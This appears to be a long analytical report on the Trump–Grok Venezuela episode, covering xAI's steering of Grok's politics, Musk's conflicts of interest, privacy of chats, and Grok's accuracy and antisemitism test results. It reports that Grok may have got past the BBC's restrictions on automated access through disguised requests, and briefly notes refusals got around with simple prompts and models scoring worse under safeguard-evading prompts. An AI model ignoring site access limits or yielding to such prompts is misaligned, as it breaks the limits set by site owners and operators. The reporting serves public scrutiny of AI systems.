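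This fits the other tests. Without xAI's political instructions, Grok was fairly neutral in the Times's test and leaned left in the Post's. Without search, it declined to choose in Convovo's. Much of Grok's conservatism on American politics seems to come from what xAI adds to the model, which is what the company can change most quickly. The Swedish result is the main evidence against this interpretation.

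But nobody has shown that xAI told Grok which sites to search. Grok writes its own search terms, and a query about immigration and crime will find different pages from one about healthcare. GPT leaned even more strongly than Grok, and OpenAI says it wants its chatbot to be objective, so a lopsided result doesn't prove that the owner intended it. Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question, though Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts.

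Convovo also found that each request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (perhaps 900 words) of text that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read. Parikh said the text could be "hidden instructions". It may just be directions for using the search tool, but xAI's parent company did not respond in time to say what it was.

### Does Grok favour Musk's candidates?

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) tested directly whether Grokipedia favours the politicians Musk supports. xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model, in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. The study compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, a computer model estimated how likely the author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. A biography's lean was the difference between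 the averages of these two estimates.

For 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared the lean with a standard score of how conservative their votes were, which runs roughly from −1 to +1. The lean rose with the score on both sites, but about twice as steeply on Grokipedia. The gap between the two encyclopedias followed a simple formula:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × conservatism score

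The formula gives a rightward shift of 0.18 for a Republican who scores +0.5, almost no shift for a Democrat at −0.3, and a leftward shift for more liberal Democrats. This explains why Grokipedia moved about nine in ten Republican biographies to the right but about half of the Democratic ones.

Koch and Posztos then looked at 27 Republicans in races where America PAC, Musk's political spending group, had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies shifted by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races without his money. The difference of 0.016 is well within the margin of error (−0.039 to 0.072). With so few politicians, the test could miss slight favouritism, but it makes strong favouritism unlikely. The test also can't fully separate praising a conservative from describing his positions.

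In a second study, *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked four language models, including Grok, to judge 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. All four rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. The study found that Grokipedia favoured economically right-wing politicians and disfavoured social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured. Musk's encyclopedia therefore has a slant he might like, but nobody has yet found that it favours particular candidates.

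### What published prompts leave out

xAI deserves some credit for publishing Grok's prompts. The Times could run its experiment because the old versions were available, and critics could see the "politically incorrect" line within hours.

However, reading the prompt isn't enough to predict how the model will behave. The Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing ideological bias, lets the model ignore users who demand a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". That instruction is even-handed, but whether the answers are non-partisan depends on the fine-tuning and the search results, neither of which is on GitHub.

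The published prompt also doesn't show who asked for a change, or whether the chatbot is running only that text. The instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts had never been in the public files. A president's adviser can treat an alarming instruction in the published prompt as a warning, but can't conclude much from finding none.

### Venezuela and the military

xAI has steered Grok's answers. The company's prompts moved Grok's political answers to the right in July 2025, and Musk publicly promised to change at least one answer, which then changed in the way he wanted. The documented cases concern Musk's reputation, Trump, South Africa, birth rates, gender and domestic politics. None concerns Venezuela, and neither the letter nor the published tests show that anyone adjusted Grok's answers about Maduro.

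There is very little evidence that Musk has steered Grok's answers on military questions. According to the Fox News reporter Miller, Musk and xAI have promoted an update of Grok as the only "non-woke" platform. That shows the company sells Grok partly on its politics, but not that anyone has adjusted its answers about the use of force. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument for it.

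The Times's method would work for Trump's reported question about Venezuela. Someone could put the question to the version of Grok running in December 2025, with and without xAI's prompt, and see whether the answer changed. Outsiders would need access to the old model, but xAI could run the test in an afternoon.

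## Does Musk have a conflict of interest when a president consults Grok?

Raskin and Garcia make two different arguments about Musk's interests. The first is that Trump risked exposing his questions about a coming military operation by putting them into a system whose owner does a great deal of business in China, an ally of Maduro. The second is that Musk could influence policy by shaping Grok's answers. Fixing one problem would not fix the other, since the answers could be slanted even if nobody at xAI could read Trump's questions.

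A conflict of interest arises when someone who owes a duty to one party has an interest that could interfere with that duty. Because the conflict can exist even if the person behaves well, the usual response is to step aside. When Tesla and SpaceX were considering a merger in October 2026, Musk called it a good idea but said he would take no part in the negotiations because he owned stakes in both companies, according to *Tesla-SpaceX merger talks could unite 30,221 Bitcoin* (2026).

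Musk's interests are easy to document, but in the Oval Office case it is less clear what duty they conflicted with. He had left government by December 2025, and a company that sells a chatbot does not promise loyalty to its users as a lawyer does to a client.

### Musk's business in China

In its annual report, Tesla (2025) put its revenue from China at $20.96 billion, or 22% of the total. A footnote in the letter posted by House Judiciary Committee Democrats quotes Newsweek's figure of $4.7 billion for April to June 2026, about 17% of that quarter's revenue.

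According to the same footnote, China accounted for more than half of Tesla's deliveries in 2025, which looks like a mistake. Tesla sold around 626,000 cars in China that year, according to StratNews Global, and about 1.6 million worldwide, so the share was nearer 38%. Newsweek may have been counting the cars Tesla builds in China, many of which it exports. *Elon Musk’s companies have billions in federal contracts but also deep ties* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the Shanghai factory made about half of all Teslas in 2024.

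Tesla's Shanghai factory gives the Chinese government more power over Musk than Tesla's sales in China do. If officials closed the factory, Tesla would lose cars meant for other countries as well as its Chinese sales, which make up about a fifth of its revenue. It has little profit to offset such a loss. Tesla's net profit fell 43% to $787 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $28.05 billion, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026).

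The Chinese government sought assurances from Musk that he would not sell Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. In 2023 Musk called himself "pro-China" and acknowledged having "some vested interests" there. Dawn's *China's view on Elon Musk?* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Musk's interests align with Beijing's. The article also pictures Musk with the American delegation during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In November, Musk told a Chinese trade body that Tesla would keep increasing production in the country, according to TechNode's *Musk pledges to boost Tesla production in China* (2026).

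The proposed merger of Tesla and SpaceX drew attention to the tension between Musk's Chinese and American businesses. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla executives had been told to prepare to separate the company's China business, because SpaceX is a major defence contractor. Reuters said it could not confirm the report (*Factbox-Tesla’s China operations, the EV maker’s global production powerhouse*, 2026). Musk called it "absurdly fake news", according to Ma and Tao's *Tesla denies report of considering selling China business* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A merger might also have needed approval from Chinese regulators, according to Dina's *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (2026). The companies ended the talks on 7 December, according to Xinhua's *Tesla, SpaceX terminate merger talks over valuation disagreements*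 (2026).

Trump himself gave the best evidence for the congressmen's worry about China, though they don't quote him when they raise it. In March 2025 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon was about to brief Musk on secret plans for a possible war with China. Trump denied it and said he wouldn't show such plans to a businessman. "Elon has businesses in China and he would be susceptible perhaps to that," he told reporters. Nine months later, if TIME's source is right, Trump was with Musk when he asked about capturing China's ally.

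### Federal money and the ownership of xAI

Musk also depends on the American government. In March 2025 Quiroz-Gutierrez put SpaceX's federal contracts at about $22 billion, a figure that came from the company and is now dated. He also cited a Washington Post analysis that found Musk's companies had received $38 billion in government contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over 20 years. xAI's Pentagon contract for Grok is worth less than 1% of SpaceX's total, so Musk could lose much more than that contract if he angered a president. When he and Trump fell out in June 2025, Trump publicly suggested cancelling Musk's contracts and subsidies.

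At the time of the Oval Office meeting, xAI was a private company that had taken over X earlier in 2025. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and later went public, according to *Musk wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). The AI business brought in $8 billion of SpaceX's $15 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, though much of the company's recent growth came from renting computing power to other AI companies, not from Grok.

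Tesla also has a direct stake in xAI. It sold xAI $430 million of its large Megapack batteries in 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to invest about $2 billion in the company. Anyone at Tesla who wanted to stay on good terms with the Chinese government would therefore have had a financial connection to Grok's maker, but such an investment doesn't give Tesla access to Grok's conversations.

When Trump consulted Grok in December 2025, it was the product of an AI and social media company. The SpaceX deal has since strengthened the congressmen's concern, because an official who asks Grok about a military operation today is using the product of a company that launches military satellites and has a stake in Pentagon spending.

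### Who can read a conversation with Grok?

The Grok app encrypts a user's question and sends it to the company's computers, which have to decrypt it before the model can process it. Signal, the messaging app that Hegseth used, encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them. A chatbot's operator therefore has access to messages that Signal's operator doesn't have, although the congressmen present the Hegseth affair as a similar lapse.

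Under xAI's consumer terms in 2025, the company could keep conversations and train its models on them unless the user opted out. Authorised staff could read some of them, for instance to investigate abuse or improve the product. xAI said that within 30 days it would delete private-mode chats and any chats a user had removed, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. If Trump or Musk used private mode in December, xAI may have deleted its copy of the chat by the end of January, nine months before the congressmen asked the White House to preserve it.

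Those terms don't entitle Musk to browse users' chats, and nobody has reported that he looked at Trump's. But a privacy policy is a company's promise about its own conduct, and Musk ran the company. Outsiders don't know whether xAI's internal controls would have stopped him from seeing a particular conversation, or kept a record if he did.

A government contract can impose tighter limits. In purchasing rules issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to forbid AI suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent. An agency can also require the supplier to keep the agency's data on separate computers and let the agency hold the logs. Grok for Government existed by December 2025, but there is no evidence that the White House used it.

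TIME doesn't say whose device or account Trump used, or whether he typed or spoke, so it is unclear who could see the conversation. If Trump borrowed Musk's phone, the exchange could have been saved in Musk's chat history, and Musk could have reread it without any special access. If Trump used an anonymous session on a White House computer, xAI's staff might not have known the questions were his.

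SpaceX's access logs, if the company still has them, could show which account Trump used and who opened the conversation afterwards. The new Congress could subpoena them, and Musk is among the likely subjects of the Democrats' investigations, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026).

The Grok chats that appeared in Google search results in 2025 were a different kind of privacy failure. Users had chosen to share them, probably expecting to send a link to one person, so this isn't evidence that Musk was reading people's chats. But an aide who used the same share button to send Trump's exchange to a colleague could have made it public.

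### What did the chatbot add to what Musk already knew?

The official said Musk was at the meeting, so he could have heard Trump's questions without Grok. If the concern is that Musk would tip off Beijing, most of the risk came from inviting him into the Oval Office, and banning chatbots from the building would not have removed that risk.

Grok could still have exposed the questions to other people. Musk might remember roughly what Trump asked, but xAI's computers would have had the exact words, along with whatever else Trump revealed over several hours. Employees could have read them, and hackers or foreign spies could have tried to steal them. Grok would matter more whenever Trump or his staff later used it without Musk present, because it would then be Musk's only source for what they asked.

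The question about Maduro's capture would have revealed less than a military plan would, because it mentioned no date or method, as far as anyone has reported. Maduro's government also had good reason to expect trouble already, since the United States had offered a $50 million reward for information leading to his arrest and American forces were attacking boats off the Venezuelan coast. Still, a hint that the president was seriously considering capturing him could have led Maduro to move or add guards.

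There is no sign that Beijing warned Maduro. A Chinese envoy met Maduro in Caracas on 2 January 2026, hours before American forces seized him, which would have been a strange time to visit if China had known about the operation. Something may still have leaked, but the congressmen's argument doesn't depend on a leak. Its aim is preventive, like that of the rule that keeps judges off cases involving companies whose shares they own. It justifies stricter handling of the president's questions without implying that Musk betrayed anyone.

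### Could Musk have slanted the answer?

Musk could have used Grok as his "AI-generated alter ego", a phrase House Oversight Committee Democrats quoted, only if he had control over it, an interest in its answers to Trump, and a practical way to shape its answer on Venezuela. Trump would also have had to rely on that answer.

Musk's control over Grok is the best supported of these claims. He ran xAI, which had already changed Grok's political answers. But calling Grok his "alter ego" overstates the resemblance, since Grok has often contradicted him.

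The congressmen's evidence about Musk's interests suggests he would have wanted the opposite of Grok's reported forecast of celebrations, which made the operation to remove Maduro look more attractive. China was one of Maduro's main backers and the largest buyer of Venezuelan oil, so an owner who wanted to please Beijing would have wanted Grok to emphasise the dangers of removing him, such as civil war or a hostile public.

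Suppose, using invented figures, that a neutral chatbot would give such an answer nine times in ten, and one slanted towards Beijing only twice in ten. Hearing the answer should then cut the odds of a pro-Beijing slant to less than a quarter of what they were before. Any plausible figures would lower the odds.

Musk had other interests that fit the answer better. He and Maduro had been enemies since Venezuela's disputed July 2024 election, when Musk accused Maduro of fraud, the two men challenged each other to a fight, and Maduro blocked X for ten days. SpaceX also stood to gain customers from a friendlier government in Caracas, and its Starlink service offered Venezuelans a month of free internet after the raid. Musk also had a reason to want Trump to enjoy talking to Grok, because billions of dollars in federal contracts were at stake.

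However, Musk has so many businesses and quarrels that he would have a motive to welcome almost any answer. If Grok had warned against the raid, critics could have pointed to Tesla's factory in Shanghai as a motive. Since his interests could explain either answer, neither would be evidence that they influenced Grok. The congressmen would need evidence that someone altered Grok, and they have none on Venezuela.

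Altering that answer would also have been awkward. xAI could have added a line about Maduro to the system prompt, but someone would have had to expect the question, and the line would have affected every user who asked about him. If Trump used Musk's account, instructions saved there would have been less noticeable, because Grok applies a user's saved instructions only to that user's conversations. Musk could also have lobbied Trump in the ordinary way, without changing the software, by suggesting how to word his questions or by commenting on the replies.

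It is also unclear how much Trump relied on the answer, which suited the military pressure he was already putting on Maduro. He reportedly concluded that Grok was "ingenious," which matters more for later decisions. If he trusts it more because its forecast seemed to come true, a slanted answer could do more harm next time.

### What the ethics laws cover

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of the criminal code, forbids executive branch employees to take part in government matters that affect their own finances. It covered Musk until May 2025, when he left his post as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who work up to 130 days in a year. It has never covered the president, whom Congress exempted.

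Even if Musk had still held his government job in December, the statute would have been a poor fit. It applies to decisions that focus on particular people or a defined group, such as a contract award, and that have a direct and predictable effect on the employee's finances. An operation against Maduro might have led Beijing to retaliate in a way that affected Tesla's sales in China, but that chain of events is long and uncertain.

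Section 207 restricts people after they leave government. It permanently bars a former employee from lobbying the government, including the president, for someone else about a specific contract or case that he worked on personally and substantially while in office. If Musk had worked on an xAI contract in government and then pressed Trump about it for the company, the ban could apply. Some former senior officials also face a broader ban for one year, but it is uncertain whether an unpaid temporary adviser like Musk counts as a senior official. To apply either ban to a chatbot's answer about Venezuelan public opinion, a prosecutor would have to argue that the answer was Musk's own attempt to influence the government on a client's behalf, and prove that he had arranged it.

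Procurement rules come closer to the congressmen's concern. Under them, a contractor has an "organisational conflict of interest" when its other business could prevent it from giving the government impartial advice. SpaceX would clearly have one if an agency hired it to evaluate rocket companies. But these rules govern contracts and were designed mainly for consultants and technical evaluators. An agency buying a general-purpose chatbot may not think of it as an adviser, and if Trump just opened the Grok app, there was probably no government contract to apply the rules to.

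As far as the public record shows, Musk broke no conflict-of-interest law by letting Trump use Grok, nor did Trump by using it. Congress wrote those laws on the assumption that advice comes from a person who holds an office or represents a client, long before officials could get it from a commercial product.

### Interested advisers and interested software

Presidents have always taken advice from people with something to gain, such as oil executives on energy policy and arms manufacturers on defence. When Musk visited the Pentagon in 2025, Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that previous administrations had also given some people access and not others. Musk still had access in September 2026, when he stood with Trump and other executives at a White House press briefing on AI, as pictured in Cortellessa's article on the letter. It seems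 odd to object to Trump asking Musk's chatbot about Venezuela if he may ask Musk directly.

Other chatbots' owners also have interests in government decisions. Google, which makes Gemini, has faced federal antitrust cases. OpenAI sells to the Pentagon, and Anthropic has been in a dispute with it. All three are affected by how the government regulates AI. A rule against consulting any chatbot whose maker has business before the government would exclude every major American one.

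Musk's case is still unusual because he combines personal control of an AI company with a recent White House job, direct access to the president and a large manufacturing business in China. He has also intervened when he disliked Grok's answers. A Google executive might want to do the same but would have to get more colleagues to agree. These are reasons to be more suspicious of Grok than of its rivals on subjects close to Musk's interests, but not to assume that the rivals are impartial.

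A conflict of interest can also be harder to notice in an answer from Grok than in an opinion from Musk himself. When Musk gives an opinion on China, his listeners know about Tesla's business there and can discount what he says. They can also ask him why he believes it and watch how he reacts. Grok states a contested political judgement in the same tone as the height of a mountain, and a user who has just received several correct facts may not consider whose interests the next answer serves.

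Trump knew whose chatbot he was using, and its owner was in the room, so he had a fair chance to be sceptical. People who read a report that a chatbot helped to write, like the officers in the ship case, may not have that chance. Staff could reduce this danger by labelling such passages and also putting important questions to a chatbot with a different owner. A second opinion would help to catch a slant, but it would increase the exposure by putting the president's question on two companies' computers.

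## How reliable is Grok in independent tests?

Raskin and Garcia call the technology "demonstrably error-prone" and cite incidents, but they give no error rate for Grok or any other chatbot. Those rates would help White House staff decide whether to check Grok's answers against another chatbot's or use the other chatbot instead.

An incident shows that something can go wrong but not how often, because nobody counts the answers that caused no trouble. Tests measure this by putting the same questions to several chatbots and counting each one's mistakes.

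Tests are poor at finding rare but serious failures, though. If a chatbot answers 2,100 questions without praising Hitler, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 1 in 700, by a standard rule of thumb (divide three by the number of questions). A test also covers only the version running that day, so one run in the week before the Hitler posts would have missed xAI's faulty instructions.

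### Which Grok did Trump ask?

xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and made it free to everyone on X, on its website and in its phone apps, according to TestingCatalog (2025). If Trump opened the ordinary app in December, he was very probably using that version. It came in two forms, one that replied quickly and one that worked through a problem first, VentureBeat reported. TIME doesn't say which he used.

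xAI has replaced the model several times since. Grok 4.20 came out in March 2026, according to a timeline kept by Sim, a software platform. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the next big release in July. Grok 4.6 followed in August. xAI's *Release Notes* also list Grok 4.7, which Convovo tested in October and which appears to be still current in December 2026.

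Grok 4.1's best-known result is its score of 1483 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. That score put it first in the ranking until Google's Gemini 3 passed it a few hours later with 1501. On this kind of scale, an 18-point gap means voters would choose Gemini's answer about 53% of the time, so the two were nearly level. The ranking measures which answers people like, and voters may not know which answer is true.

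xAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.22% for Grok 4.1 on requests for information, down from 12.09%, according to *Grok 4.1*, an article on a small AI news site. xAI measured this with its own internal prompts, so the figure can't be compared with a rival's.

Most of the outside tests described below used versions earlier or later than Grok 4.1. No known test compared Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.7 on the same questions about the news or antisemitism, so nobody can say how much more reliable Grok has become on either topic since Trump's session.

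### Two news tests with opposite results

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions between 9 and 22 February 2026. Each day, an AI model wrote questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages. Each question asked for one specific fact, such as a figure or a place, and offered five possible answers. The chatbots could search the web. The study used Grok 4, from July 2025.

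Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, ran a different kind of test, which it describes in *Introducing NewsBench*. The startup gave four chatbots 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects, let them answer freely, and checked the answers for false claims. It published the results in May 2026.

| Chatbot | Correct answers, Suzgun and colleagues | Answers with at least one factual error, Forum AI |
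|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 95.6% (Gemini 3 Flash), 93.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 25% |
| Grok | 95.0% (Grok 4) | 43% |
| Claude | 90.4% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) | 41% |
| ChatGPT | 85.0% (GPT-5) | 9% |

Grok came second of six in the first test and last of four in the second. ChatGPT went the other way. (The sixth model in the first test, the older GPT-4o mini, scored 69.0%.)

Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues checked one fact per question, while Forum AI marked an answer as wrong if it contained any false claim. If Grok got 5% of individual facts wrong and a typical answer contained ten facts, about 40% of its answers would contain at least one error, close to what Forum AI found. A chatbot that writes shorter or more cautious answers would do better on Forum AI's measure even if its underlying knowledge were no better. The tests also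 covered different model versions. Forum AI's examples include answers from GPT-5.5, a later model than the GPT-5 in the February test.

Each test has weaknesses that affect Grok's ranking. In February, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, more than any other chatbot, while Claude never did and GPT-5 hardly ever did. The BBC restricts automated access to its pages, and Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok may be less careful about such restrictions. They mention a report that asking Grok to fetch one page set off 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none identified as xAI's. Grok may therefore have read the articles behind the questions more often than its rivals did. Users still benefit from right answers obtained that way, but Grok's advantage would shrink on subjects the BBC hadn't covered.

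The multiple-choice format also inflates every chatbot's score. When the researchers repeated one day's questions without the five options, Grok's score fell by 13 points, less than most of the others, and the ranking stayed the same.

Forum AI used AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a bipartisan panel of experts 86% of the time. The remaining disagreement could affect every figure, but it is unlikely to account for the gap between 9% and 43%. Grok trailed Claude by two points, a gap that chance alone could produce with about 3,100 answers from each.

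Grok did worse on elections. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story on the same study, puts Grok's error rate on election questions at nearly 52%, compared with nearly 36% for all four chatbots combined. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 31%. xAI did not comment, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

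In an answer about tensions with Iran, Grok incorrectly wrote that American assessments had found no effective Iranian navy, air force or advanced air defences still operating. Public reporting had described those forces as degraded but not gone. The difference would matter to an official planning a flight over Iran, and nothing in the answer's wording indicated the error. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors.

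Forum AI also found that Grok cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, such as China's CGTN or Russia's RT, in 44% of its foreign policy answers, compared with 51% for ChatGPT. If Beijing wanted to influence what an American official reads, getting its own media into chatbots' search results would be easier than asking Musk for help, and would also work on his competitors' chatbots.

In both tests, models generally did poorly on badly worded questions. Suzgun and colleagues added a small false assumption to some questions, as a user might after misremembering a headline. Models that scored between 88% and 96% on the original versions got 19% to 70% right on the altered ones. The most vulnerable model accepted the false assumption 64% of the time. A president who only partly remembers a briefing is likely to ask questions of this kind.

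### The chance of an error in 30 questions

TIME reported that Trump questioned Grok for hours. Nobody has said how many questions he asked, but 30 is a reasonable number for a long session. From a measured error rate, one can calculate the chance that at least one of 30 answers is wrong.

Take the 95% that Grok 4 scored in February. The chance that it gets two questions right in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For 30 in a row, we multiply 0.95 by itself 30 times:

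chance of at least one wrong answer = 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

So a chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 79% chance of making at least one mistake in the session. The table shows the same calculation for other accuracy rates.

| Source of the rate | Error rate | Wrong answers expected in 30 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, five options (Suzgun and colleagues) | 5% | 1.5 | 79% |
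| Grok 4, no options (same study, approximate) | 18% | 5.4 | 99.7% |
| ChatGPT (Forum AI) | 9% | 2.7 | 94% |
| Grok (Forum AI) | 43% | 12.9 | Almost certain |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. In a real conversation it often does, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input and one bad source can cause errors in several replies. When errors cluster, more sessions have no errors, but those that do have errors tend to have more of them. In the extreme case, where all 30 answers were right or wrong together, the chance of any error would be only 5%.

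The rates also come from questions whose answers someone could look up, so they don't apply to forecasts or to questions about how history will judge a president.

Subject to those reservations, switching from Grok to ChatGPT, the most accurate chatbot in Forum AI's test, would cut the expected number of faulty answers from about 13 in 30 to about three. Staff would still have to check all 30, because they wouldn't know which were faulty.

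### Admitting ignorance

Grok's best result comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A model gains points for right answers and loses them for wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In April 2026, two versions of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rates of the models tested, at 17% and 22%. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, with 57% of its answers correct.

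The 17% is the share of the questions Grok failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer when it could have declined, as calculated by Artificial Analysis. It is not the share of all Grok's answers that were wrong. A model that got 50 questions out of 100 right and had a rate of 17% would have answered eight or nine of the other 50 wrongly and declined to answer most of the rest.

Grok's willingness to say "I don't know" is useful, but this test measures what a model knows without looking anything up, and the Grok app searches the web. Chatbots that search have tended to stop declining to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates media outlets, audits leading chatbots by prompting them about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later,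 while the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Grok was one of the ten chatbots in the 2025 audit. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that the average share repeating a false claim had fallen to just over 28% for 11 chatbots by January 2026, though that round used only ten false claims. These averages can't show whether Grok still says "I don't know" as readily when it can search the web.

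In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results for newer versions of Grok can't be compared directly with those from April.

Grok's general ability has clearly improved. On its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August, 23 points higher than Grok 4.3. That put Grok level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 63. The ranking is now out of date, since OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.1 Sol by October, but it shows that xAI was building models about as capable as its competitors' in the months before the congressmen wrote their letter.

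### Antisemitism and extremism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the comparison most relevant to the Hitler posts. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 conversations with six chatbots. ADL researchers asked survey and open-ended questions, held longer conversations, and had the chatbots summarise documents and interpret images. People and AI models then scored how well each chatbot recognised and rebutted hateful claims. The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* gives the scores out of 100.

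| Chatbot | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

Grok does stand out in this test, finishing ten points behind Meta's Llama and with less than half the score of any of the other four models. ADL designed its prompts to resemble those of average users rather than "bad actors", so xAI can't blame this result on people goading the chatbot, as it partly did with Grok's posts in July 2025. The testing also began in August 2025, after xAI had removed the instructions it held responsible for those posts.

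The score doesn't mean that Grok was antisemitic in 79% of conversations. Gizmodo reported that Grok largely passed the survey part and lost its points elsewhere. On average, the six chatbots did worst at summarising documents, where ADL marked them down for giving arguments for a hateful theory without calling it harmful or offering counterarguments. Some people would say that a summary should only report what the document contains. ADL also scored responses to anti-Zionist claims, and many people dispute its view of when opposition to Zionism is antisemitic. But ADL applied the same standards to all six chatbots, and the other five met them better than Grok.

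This result is also dated. ADL finished testing in October 2025, before xAI released Grok 4.1, and cautioned that the same tests might now give different results. Even so, Raskin and Garcia would have made a better case by citing the index, published nine months before their letter, than by quoting Grok's remark about Musk's "recent tweaks".

ADL did not test how chatbots respond to users who deliberately try to make them misbehave. Several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings in normal use on the AILuminate benchmark, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but every model tested did worse when testers used prompts written to get around the safeguards. To judge whether Grok's behavior in July 2025 reflected a special weakness to goading, we would need to know whether its score fell further than other models' scores.

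### What xAI discloses

Outsiders can test Grok's answers, but they depend on xAI to learn how it makes and checks the model. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its *xAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives xAI zero for disclosing which of its products supply the most user data for training. Instead of a list, it could quote only general terms saying that users may provide personal information in what they type. xAI also gave no information on the software that collects web pages for training, which makes the report about disguised requests harder to check.

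In the same month, the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on their safety frameworks, risk assessments and current harms. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and Musk helped fund it in 2015. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that xAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek received some of the worst grades. Few companies scored much above a C in any category.

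Those grades measure a company's precautions, and a careless company can still make an accurate chatbot. They are more useful for judging whether xAI would catch the next bad instruction before it reached users, which can't be determined from accuracy scores.

### Is Grok worse than its rivals?

These tests don't show Grok to be unusually inaccurate. Claude made almost as many errors in Forum AI's test, GPT-5 made three times as many in the February test, and Grok 4.20 was better than its competitors at not guessing. Raskin and Garcia's description of Grok as "demonstrably error-prone" is fair, but it would also fit any other chatbot Trump might have used.

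Grok's record is worse on antisemitism and extremism, where it came last by a clear margin in the one large comparison. xAI is also among the weaker companies on safety practices, along with Meta and DeepSeek. Both findings date from around the time of Trump's session, so they apply more to the version he used, or its immediate predecessor, than to Grok 4.7. They are good reasons for a government to be wary of buying from xAI, but they have much less bearing on whether Grok could tell a president how Venezuelans felt about Maduro.

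## Was Grok's answer about Venezuela sound advice?

According to TIME, Grok told Trump in December 2025 that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate if Maduro fell. No other advice from Grok to a president is public, so this is the only answer outsiders can check. The forecast held up fairly well, but it was easy to get right and covered only a small part of what a president would need to know before ordering a raid.

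### Polls before and after the raid

Several firms polled Venezuelans about American intervention before the raid of 3 January 2026. Al Jazeera's *‘The homeland is the homeland’* (2025) reported a poll by the Caracas firm Datanálisis. Latin Times reported an AtlasIntel poll that separated people living in Venezuela from those who had left, and New Lines Magazine reported one by DC Consultores.

More polls followed within weeks of the raid. CBS News' *Survey shows strong support for U.S. role in Venezuela after Maduro's removal* covered one by Meganálisis, another Caracas firm, and Latin Times covered one that the data company Premise ran for The Economist through a phone app. Gold Glove Consulting's *Venezuelans Hopeful, But Desire Quicker Transition* (2026) used face-to-face interviews.

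| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DC Consultores, October 2025 | 1,103 residents | 86% supported Trump's actions at the time |
| Datanálisis, November 2025 | Residents | 23% for a foreign military attack, 55% against |
| AtlasIntel, before the raid | Residents and emigrants | 34% of residents and 64% of emigrants for US intervention |
| Meganálisis, January 2026 | More than 1,000 residents | 92% grateful to Trump for removing Maduro |
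| Premise, 9–13 January 2026 | 600 residents | 13% opposed to the capture |
| Gold Glove, 24–30 January 2026 | 1,000 residents | 55% for the capture, 34% against |

In November 55% of residents opposed an attack, and in late January 55% supported the capture. Some of that change comes from the wording, since "a foreign military attack" sounds worse than the capture of one hated man. Events probably explain much of the rest. Opponents in November mostly feared civilian deaths, civil war, chaos and a longer economic crisis. The raid was short and no civil war followed, so by late January some of them could approve of it.

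The DC Consultores result concerned Trump's policy in October, when American forces were attacking boats at sea, so it may not be the outlier it appears to be. In the same poll, 49% thought Trump should capture key figures in the Venezuelan government.

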